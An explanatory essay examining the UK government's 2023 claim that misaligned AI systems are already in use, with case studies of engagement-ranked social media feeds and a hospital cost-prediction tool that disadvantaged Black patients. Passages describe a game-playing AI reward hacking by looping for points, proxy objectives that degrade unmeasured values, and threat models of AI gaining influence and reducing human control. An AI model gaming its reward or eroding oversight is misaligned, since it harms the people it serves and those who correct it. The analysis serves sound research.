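# Handing Important Decisions to Misaligned AI Systems Already in Use

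## The 2023 claim and the terms it depends on

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what people want it to. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Much of the writing on the subject concerns systems that nobody has built yet. *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper the UK government published in October 2023 to inform that year's AI Safety Summit, warned that people might hand control of important decisions to misaligned systems. The warning began with the claim that organisations around the world were "already deploying misaligned AI systems" that caused harm in unexpected ways. The paper did not represent government policy. Outside experts, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, commented on it without endorsing its views.

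### The route from harm to dependence

The UK government's *Frontier AI* makes the argument in three short paragraphs. It first describes how recommendation algorithms have increased the consumption of extremist content, and how medical algorithms have misdiagnosed patients or recommended the wrong prescriptions. People still give such systems more control, often because the systems are at least as effective as human decision-makers or cost less. As the systems become more capable and autonomous, competition strengthens the incentive to use them.

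Human psychology can also lead people to rely more on AI systems, even when those systems may be misaligned. The paper cites a Deloitte survey in which 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that it always gave correct answers, and 38% believed it was unbiased. It also lists known biases: automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it), confirmation bias (favouring what one already believes) and anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it were a person).

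In the last step, the handover becomes harder to reverse. Once production depends on AI, keeping or restoring human control costs more. The systems may also change finance or other complex institutions in ways that people do not understand, which makes removing the systems risky. Society could then drift away from its long-term interests without any developer intending it. People might see this happening and still fail to stop it, as with climate change.

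The steps about deployment, harm and continued reliance are claims about the world in 2023, and anyone can check them against cases. The remaining steps are forecasts about the long run and need a different kind of evidence.

The UK government distinguished this route from a second one, in which AI systems themselves act to gain influence and reduce human control. The second route would require a system that is both disposed to do this and able to overcome countermeasures. Handing over control requires neither, since clerks, managers and ministers give the system its control. The two routes can combine, because a system that already holds authority can more easily gain more. The paper called the likelihood of these outcomes controversial. Many experts consider it very low, some think the subject distracts from present harms, and others consider a permanent and catastrophic loss of control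 a real possibility.

Later official reports kept the division but applied the labels differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the first route "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserved "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that, and it covered automation bias separately, under risks to human autonomy. By that definition, the harms at the start of the 2023 passage are not loss of control.

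Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, take the opposite view. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that it has long been possible to lose control to quite unsophisticated AI. Control in this sense always belongs to someone, at some level, so a bank can be fully in control of its loan software while the applicant is not.

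### Misalignment, failure, misuse and policy

A system is misaligned when its objective differs from the intentions of the people it should serve. A common cause is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity such as clicks or cost that the system optimises instead of what people want.

Delegation means passing a decision to a system. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, take the concept from economics, where a "principal" charges an "agent" with fulfilling her goals. They point out that the agent needs some discretion to be useful, and that this discretion is what makes a mismatch of goals harmful. An official who has the right to overrule a program but never does has delegated the decision, even without a formal handover.

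In their account, a mismatch can arise because the principal has not worked out what she wants, because she conveys it badly, or because the system carries it out badly. Some researchers do not count the last as an alignment problem, since a program that crashes while attempting the right thing is not obviously misaligned.

Suppose a city housing office uses software to decide which tenants' repair requests its crews handle first. The office wants the most dangerous faults fixed first, but danger is hard to measure, so the supplier trains the software to maximise the number of requests closed each week. The software puts dripping taps at the top of the list, because a crew can fix ten of them in a day, while a tenant with a faulty gas boiler waits. The software is good at the task it was trained for, but the office would agree, if it looked, that the task is the wrong one. This is misalignment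 with the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use.

The same tenant could wait for other reasons. The supplier might have trained the software to rank requests by danger, but on old inspection records full of errors, so that it scores a leaking boiler as harmless. This is a functional failure, meaning harm that arises because a system does its task badly, whatever its objective. A clerk with a grudge might enter false details to push one family's requests to the bottom, which is misuse. Or the office might know that tenants eventually give up on expensive repairs, and order software that puts those repairs last to save money. In that case, the software harms tenants by doing what its deployer wants.

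All four look the same to someone in the cold flat, but a different remedy would help in each case: a new objective, better data and testing, tighter access to the system, or pressure on the office from tenants, courts and voters.

### Aligned with whom?

Whether the cost-cutting version counts as misaligned depends on whose intentions one measures it against. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, which takes in the welfare of everyone the system affects. In their example, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. They give two versions, which differ only in Mark's reaction. In the first, he finds out and does not change course, so the system has served its operator but failed society.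 In the second, he is dismayed, and the system has failed him as well because he gave it too narrow a goal.

It is harder to judge whether a system is aligned with society than with its operator, because the members of a society seldom all want the same thing. Korinek and Balwit cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that, in general, no method except dictatorship turns individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking, so they use a partial ranking. A system violates social alignment when it makes choices that contradict what people generally agree on, for example that saving lives is good and that active discrimination against minorities is bad. Where people disagree, calling a system "misaligned with the public" may mean little more than that the speaker dislikes the result.

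The list of relevant parties also needs to include more than the operator and society. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties (the AI system, its user, its developer and society) and counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one at another's expense. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) concentrates on the developer and the user because the developer chooses, maintains and may revise every feature the user encounters. It also concedes that the developer and the deployer can be different parties. When they are, the deployer belongs on the list too. The housing software's supplier, the office, the tenants and the city's taxpayers could each judge the software differently.

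*The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), a paper on language models, warns that vague talk of alignment lets people pass off particular, local values as universal ones. Not saying whom an AI system should be aligned with creates this risk. The UK government paper is inconsistent about this. Its glossary refers to human values and intentions, its description of discriminatory output as a kind of alignment problem refers to what developers intended, and the end of its passage on handing over control refers to the long-term interests of society.

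### The source behind the opening sentence

The sentence about misaligned systems already in use has one footnote, which cites *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). In that paper, Raji, Kumar and colleagues made a different complaint, arguing that deployed AI systems often do not work. From a database of over 800 AI incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups: tasks that no system could do, engineering errors, breakdowns after deployment, and false or inflated claims about what a product can do. In one example, New York's transport authority ran a facial recognition pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, and the programme still went ahead.

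Raji and colleagues were impatient with the vocabulary of alignment. They wrote that fear of misspecified objectives presumes an industry that can get AI systems to carry out any clearly declared objective, so that the main difficulty is choosing a good one. In their view, much of the industry could not yet make systems work well enough to pose that danger. The British government thus supported a claim about misaligned systems by citing researchers who thought that worry premature. They were writing in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, and their remark fits a botched scoring formula better than a system that reliably does whatever its training rewarded. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced their taxonomy under "product functionality issues", a better label for it than misalignment.

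The mismatch matters because functional failures should become rarer as systems improve, whereas a bad proxy can do more damage in a better system, which will find more ways to increase the proxy. The diagnoses also suggest different reasons why people keep using a harmful system. The UK government paper attributed continued use to effectiveness and low cost, but effectiveness cannot be the reason when a product does not work. Inflated claims and buyers who cannot check them are more likely reasons in that case.

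A British case in Raji and colleagues shows how hard the diagnosis can be. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams that international students had taken in the UK, and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to validate the results, started cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure because the system lacked enough protection for the falsely accused, but they could not establish whether ETS had tuned the model to catch cheaters even if that meant falsely accusing more people. If it had, the case looks like a bad objective or a deliberate choice; otherwise, the model may simply have been inaccurate.

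The two complaints overlap in one part of the taxonomy. Raji and colleagues say that some tasks are impossible in practice because no data exist on the thing people care about, and that developers then fall back on inappropriate proxies. Their main example is predictive policing, which calls for accurate data on when and where crimes occur. Police forces instead have records shaped by who reports crime and where officers patrol. A model that predicts those records well may still predict crime badly, and it is equally accurate to say that such a system does not work or that it optimises the wrong thing.

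### Whether present systems deserve the word

The philosopher Leonard Dung argued in 2023 that contemporary AI systems are sometimes misaligned, and he proposed a way to tell. He calls a system misaligned if it does not pursue the goals its designers want it to pursue. He uses "goal" in a loose sense, in which a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Bad results alone do not show misalignment, because one also has to rule out that the system merely lacked the ability to do better. A weak chess program that loses to mediocre players, for example, still has the goal of winning.

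Dung discusses two examples. In the first, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for its game score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a place where it could collect more points by circling endlessly, crashing into another boat and a wall, than by playing as intended, and it made no attempt to race. The second example is ChatGPT as of January 2023. OpenAI had used human feedback to discourage false and offensive answers, but ChatGPT still confidently stated falsehoods (in one case that 47 is larger than 64), and users could coax it into making racist remarks.

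Dung gives three reasons to think that these failures are not merely due to a lack of ability. Steering round the course, as OpenAI wanted, is easier than discovering that loop. Weaker systems sometimes behave better because they cannot find the exploit. With language models, a small change in the request, such as telling the model to think step by step, can produce a correct answer, which suggests that the model already had the ability.

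The boat easily passes this test, but ChatGPT's arithmetic is a less clear case. Dung concedes that alignment and capability cannot always be separated, because a more capable chatbot might generalise better from its training feedback and make fewer false statements.

Even if one accepts both examples, they support only part of the 2023 claim. Dung measures systems against their designers' intentions, so a system that serves its designers at the public's expense does not count as misaligned. Dung also expects misaligned systems to be less useful, which gives people a reason not to deploy them, but the British passage describes people deploying them anyway. Both can be right, because a misaligned system can still be useful to the person who deploys it. For example, software that closes the most repair requests suits a housing manager whose bosses count closed requests.

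The best reason not to use "misalignment" so broadly comes from alignment research itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups risks by what would reduce them: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means that a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Mistakes are harms that a system causes unknowingly, and ordinary safety engineering and more capable systems make them rarer. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where correcting any single system would not have prevented the harm, and they often call for new norms or institutions. Calling all of these misalignment directs attention to the model even when it is following its instructions and the problem lies with whoever chose its objective.

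Shah and colleagues are mainly concerned with far more powerful systems, but their definition of misalignment still covers quite ordinary ones. They apply "knowingly" to any harmful factor present in the system or its training process, whether or not the system could put it into words. If a system jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody had told it about the funeral, that is a mistake rather than misalignment. Loan software that marks applicants down because of their protected status is misaligned, and so is a chatbot that tends to agree with whatever its user believes. Their objection does not refute the 2023 claim where someone can show a gap between what a particular system optimises and what particular people intended.

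### Four questions for each case

Testing the claim on a real deployment comes down to four questions.

1. What decision passed to the system? Routine acceptance counts as much as a formal handover. A tool that staff consult and often overrule has little authority to begin with.

2. What did the system optimise, and what did people want from it? The answer has to name the people: developer, deployer, user or public.

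3. Did the harm come from that gap, from poor performance, or from a deliberate choice? More than one can be true of the same system, and sometimes, as with the language tests, the public record does not settle it.

4. What happened to the system's authority once people knew about the harm? The deployer may have withdrawn it, narrowed it, left it alone or extended it. Misaligned software that its deployer promptly switches off is no example of what the British paper described. The answer can also change the answer to the third question, because an operator who learns that a proxy does harm and leaves it running has by then made a deliberate choice.

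## Social media ranking trained on engagement

A social media feed is a list of posts that software selects and orders for each user. Early feeds started with the newest post from the accounts a person followed. Most large platforms now rank posts by engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares, viewing time and other behaviour that a platform can count. The ranking system decides what each person sees next, a small decision repeated on an enormous scale. People can scroll past its choices, but they may never see a post far down the list.

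Recommendation algorithms were the UK government's first example of harmful systems already in use. Researchers can rerank a feed or switch the ranking off and compare the results, so some of the evidence about these algorithms comes from randomised experiments.

### From predicted reactions to a ranked list

Ranking starts with a pool of candidate posts. On X, formerly Twitter, the pool includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will react in each of several ways. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, among them retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen for that reaction, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

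score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

The weights given to different kinds of engagement can decide which post ranks highest. Facebook's weights became public in 2021 through leaked documents. In a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported an internal point system in which a like earned one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

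Suppose one user's candidate posts are a cousin's photo of her garden and an article accusing the town council of wasting money on a cycle lane. This example uses invented probabilities and omits the multipliers.

| Reaction | Points | Garden photograph | Cycle lane article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
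| Score | | 0.80 | 1.75 |

If all three reactions counted equally, the photograph would score 0.35 and the article 0.19. With Facebook's points, the article scores much higher than the photograph, although the user is six times as likely to like the photograph. Valuing a comment at thirty likes is enough to produce this result, even if nobody at the company prefers arguments about cycle lanes.

The real formula was more complicated. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a measure of a ranking change's success, so it is unclear how directly they entered the ranking itself. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of later reporting by the Washington Post, describes a ranking score that drew on more than 10,000 variables. In January 2018, a reshare added five points to the score and a comment added between 15 and 30, so comments heavily outweighed likes in this score too.

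### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The point system was part of a change that Facebook announced in January 2018. Adam Mosseri, its head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the company would prioritize posts that started conversations between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook and presented this as a sacrifice.

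The company also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on internal documents, the company quickly put together its new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), that December.

The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant ones. But in surveys that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had got worse.

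Facebook's researchers believed that publishers and political parties were writing posts to provoke outrage because they had learned that it produced comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties told the company that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. In memos that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed, data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares gave angry voices more reach, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

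Some of these witnesses had a motive to blame the ranking. BuzzFeed's chief executive, who complained that it rewarded divisive material, ran a company whose traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. The parties were excusing their own behaviour. But Facebook received similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and its data scientists had less reason to find fault with their employer's product. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the ranking for all polarisation, but the researchers' complaint was narrower.

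Facebook's next decisions matter more for the claim about handing over control. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that had travelled far from the person who first wrote them. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* recounts that another proposal that year, to reduce the weight of emoji reactions, was dropped at the last moment. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts likely to gather engagement further down a chain of reshares, but only for civic and health content. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. When the team asked to go further in April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but the team's leader wrote afterwards that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

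An internal post at Facebook proposed extending the change to all content in countries at risk of violence, because the software that recognised civic posts missed many of them there. Under the proposal, the company would track inflammatory content, misinformation, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI, its engagement metric) and the number of sessions. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction to one and a half times that of a like, and later that year it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. After that, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021). In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

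Most of the press attention went to the angry face, which was somewhat misleading. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the extra weight applied to all five new emojis, including "love" and "haha". Comments also mattered more than emoji reactions. If every emoji reaction to the cycle lane article were an angry face, and angry faces earned nothing, the article's score would drop from 1.75 to 1.25 and it would still beat the garden.

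Whether this was misalignment depends partly on the date. In early 2018, Facebook was both developer and deployer, its stated aim was closer relationships, and its proxy for that aim rewarded arguments between strangers. This fits the definition well if the stated aim was sincere. By 2020, the chief executive had heard about the side effects and was declining fixes that might reduce engagement. From then on, the harm was at least partly a business decision, as in the version of Korinek and Balwit's example where the developer finds out and does not change course. Facebook did change course, though slowly and on selected topics.

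### Why a partial objective can lower the total

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that leave something out, with content recommendation as the worked example. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute leaves less for the others. The system receives a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving that proxy for as long as it can.

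Suppose the system has settled into a final state while some attribute outside the proxy is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little would free resources that the system could use to increase an attribute inside the proxy, so the state was not final. Therefore, if the system settles at all, every attribute outside the proxy will be at its lowest possible value.

In one example, the designer of a feed cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

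If revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total is 16. The system moves resources evenly from diversity and well-being, which the proxy omits, to revenue and quality, which it measures. The total rises at first, peaks at 20 when all four stand at 5, and then falls. When diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and quality stand at about 7.1 each, and the total is 14.1, lower than where it began. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. A company that checked its results early would have seen both the proxy and the total improving.

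The loss stops at 14.1 here because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers losses of any size, and it needs two conditions:

- Far enough in any direction, the world becomes either impossible to reach or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact, for every level of utility.) Diminishing returns can produce this, since each extra unit of revenue then adds less value for the resources it takes.
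- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh all the gains.

When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whatever optimisation method the system uses. The first condition is also necessary, because without it the system can keep improving its score on some incomplete proxies while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

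Even a small error in a proxy can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* describes a case where the proxy's only error is a small reward for reaching an intermediate step, one twentieth of the reward for the final goal. Going on to the final goal means a very long wait before the next reward, so the system scores highest on the proxy by staying at the intermediate step forever. Comments on Facebook look like such a step, since they were supposed to be a means to closer relationships.

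Facebook's ranking departs from the theorem because the company kept revising the ranking's objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every revision brings an improvement if the system wastes nothing, the world changes slowly compared with the revisions, and each new proxy includes whatever people care about most at that point. But Facebook would not launch a change that noticeably lowered MSI, so it was using the faulty measure to judge corrections to that measure.

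None of this shows where a real feed falls on the curve. A platform might still be on the part where more engagement also means more value, and only measurement can show whether it is.

### Extremist content on YouTube, Reddit and Gab

The UK government's source for its statement about the consumption of extremist content was *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used automated accounts to study YouTube, the discussion site Reddit and the social network Gab over two weeks in January and February 2019. Earlier studies had found extreme far-right material on Gab.

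The study used three YouTube accounts, each subscribed to the same 20 channels, ten far-right and ten apolitical. For a week the accounts only visited the homepage. Then one account began watching far-right videos seven times out of ten, another watched mostly apolitical videos, and the third watched nothing. Two researchers classified the recommended videos as moderate, fringe or extreme, where extreme meant glorifying or justifying violence, or describing people as less than human.

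After the first account began consuming far-right content, YouTube became twice as likely to show it extreme videos and 1.39 times as likely to show it fringe ones. It also placed extreme videos higher, at a median position of 5 out of 18, compared with 10 for moderate videos. Whittaker and colleagues tested Reddit in almost the same way and found no significant increase. They also compared Gab's three timelines and found no promotion of extreme posts, although the "Popular" timeline favoured fringe posts over moderate ones. Technical faults limited the Gab test to five sessions.

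The source found amplification on one of three platforms. It measured what the platforms displayed, whereas the UK government wrote about consumption. The difference may not be large on YouTube, since a company executive had told a British parliamentary committee that about 70% of viewing came from recommendations. Still, bots cannot show what people would have chosen to watch. The account also already subscribed to ten far-right channels, so the result is some evidence about people who seek out such material but very little about people who have never looked for it.

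Other research puts more weight on viewers' own choices. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites several later studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or links on other websites. An earlier analysis by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev found that YouTube steered traffic towards mainstream channels. Like several studies that reached the opposite conclusion, it used recommendations that YouTube had not personalised to anyone's history, which is a serious limitation when personalisation is the suspected cause.

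Evidence about subscriptions is also inconclusive, because ranking can influence what people subscribe to. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that people whom the researchers moved to X's ranked feed started following more conservative activists. A researcher who later traced those users' reading to the accounts they followed might wrongly conclude that ranking played no part. The British sentence is plausible for some YouTube users in 2019, but as a general statement about recommendation algorithms it goes well beyond its source.

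### What users click on and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement is a good measure of what people want, in a study of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

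The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers in the newest-first feed varied), and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24 each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets, engagement conflicted with users' stated wishes. The system can be called misaligned with its users on political tweets, but the overall rating makes it hard to call it misaligned with them in general.

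Ranking posts by what people say they want solves only part of the problem. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences, which produced a calmer and less partisan list. Most of this change came from dropping tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, and a platform could search far more widely for civil posts from the other side. Still, ranking by stated preferences might leave people worse informed about their political opponents.

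These results describe how people felt immediately after reading a tweet. To test whether a feed changes attitudes over a longer period, researchers have to change what people see and measure their attitudes later.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on X during the 2024 American election campaign. *Science* published the work in 2025. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw at the start.

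After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved flagged posts down some participants' feeds and added them to others' for a week, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostility rated it 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate a change of this size to about three years of the long-run trend in American polarisation. That comparison makes a small effect sound large, and the uncertainty range for the warming effect was 0.15 to 4.06 points. But the intervention was also small, since it lasted one week and did not delete any posts.

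The experiment found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares. Together with Facebook's experience after it stopped counting the angry face, this suggests that some of the harm can be removed without reducing engagement much. Zuckerberg's caution may still have some basis, because a study of this size could miss a drop of a fraction of a per cent, and a company with billions of users might care about that. Hostile posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that ranking for engagement probably promotes hostile posts indirectly, because political posts as a group get more engagement than other posts.

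Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking instead of a modified version. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the ranked feed or to a newest-first feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants had used the ranked feed beforehand and others the newest-first feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

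Switching on the ranked feed raised engagement and moved political opinions to the right. People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their feelings about the two parties did not change. Compared with the newest-first feed, the ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists, and it favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones.

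Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was gone. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on political attitudes, since it only tested switching from ranked feeds to chronological ones.

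Another possible explanation is that the participants who started on the newest-first feed respond differently to new material. Only 24% of participants were in this group, and they had deliberately chosen that feed. The researchers could not rule this explanation out. People also disagree deeply about which political opinions are better, so a shift to the right is not a harm in itself or a clear breach of widely shared values. The more troubling finding is that a ranking system changed users' opinions on public questions without their asking it to. It is not known whether X's owner wanted this result. An earlier study found a tilt to the right on Twitter in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

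Feelings towards the other party changed in one of the two experiments on X but not in the other. The interventions were quite different, though. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the hostile political posts from view in one of their groups, whereas choosing between X's two feeds changes the whole mix of news, entertainment and politics.

### Choice of feed as a remedy

Regulators have mostly responded by asking platforms to explain their ranking and to offer an alternative. Whittaker and colleagues, reviewing the rules in 2021, found that governments concentrated on illegal posts and transparency, and said little about legal material that a system promotes. In 2019 the British government proposed that companies should ensure their algorithms did not favour extreme content in pursuit of engagement, but its final plans in 2020 barely mentioned algorithms. The European Union's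 draft Digital Services Act would have required very large platforms to disclose the main factors in their ranking and offer at least one version not based on a profile of the user.

The final Act kept that option. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to make it easier for Dutch users to choose a feed not based on profiling and to stop the apps from switching back to the profiled one. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design, including its personalised recommendations, was addictive in a way that broke the Act.

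An alternative feed gives users back some authority, but the company still chooses the default. X's default in 2023 was the ranked feed, and 76% of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using it when they enrolled. The experiment also suggests that opting out has a limited effect. People who left the ranked feed still followed the accounts they had added while using it, and seven weeks later their political views were similar to those of people who had stayed.

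## Clinical software for cancer, opioid risk and extra care

The UK government's other examples of harmful systems in use were medical misdiagnosis and incorrect prescriptions. Its paper cited one magazine article for each. The first article is about Watson, which IBM sold as an adviser on cancer treatment. The second is about NarxCare, software that scores patients' opioid risk, and a woman in severe pain whom doctors turned away.

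Neither product clearly had the wrong objective. Software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care is a much clearer case, but that passage leaves it out. All three systems are older than the current generation of language models, and NarxCare's overdose score is an ordinary statistical formula, so their error rates are poor evidence about the accuracy of newer clinical AI.

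### Predicting cost to find the sickest patients

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the people likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

The software is usually secret, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the inputs, scores and objective of one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The tool was Impact Pro, a product of Optum, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth. It used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital treated this prediction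 as a measure of medical need. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

Two patients can have the same medical costs even when one is sicker. Suppose a year of full treatment for any chronic condition costs $2,500. Anna has two conditions and gets all the treatment she needs, for $5,000. Ruth has four, but she works shifts and lives two bus rides from the clinic, so she gets only half the treatment she needs, which also costs $5,000. Software that predicts both bills perfectly will give them the same score, although Ruth has twice as many conditions. If she misses more appointments and her expected bill falls to $4,000, she will rank below Anna, even though her health may be getting worse.

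Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern by race in the hospital's records, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers list possible reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes, but could not separate their effects with the data they had.

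The tool predicted spending well. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

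The paper's best-known result, from a simulation, is that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no software could know in advance.

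In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the target each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target of the prediction | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
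| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model that predicted illness also identified more illness overall, but less of the spending.

### Whose objective was wrong

UnitedHealth replied that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). This was true, and the problem was that the model was designed to predict cost. It did that task well, so this was not a functional failure.

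There were also reasons for choosing cost. Sicker people cost more on average, and hospitals had signed contracts that made them bear some of the financial risk of their patients' care. The programme was partly meant to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them on how well they predicted cost.

But the tool's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, and total cost was the wrong target for that. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management programmes do not reduce every kind of cost. They work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The tool was misaligned with patients, and with the hospital to the extent that the hospital wanted to help the sickest. It was less misaligned with a payer that cared only about large bills.

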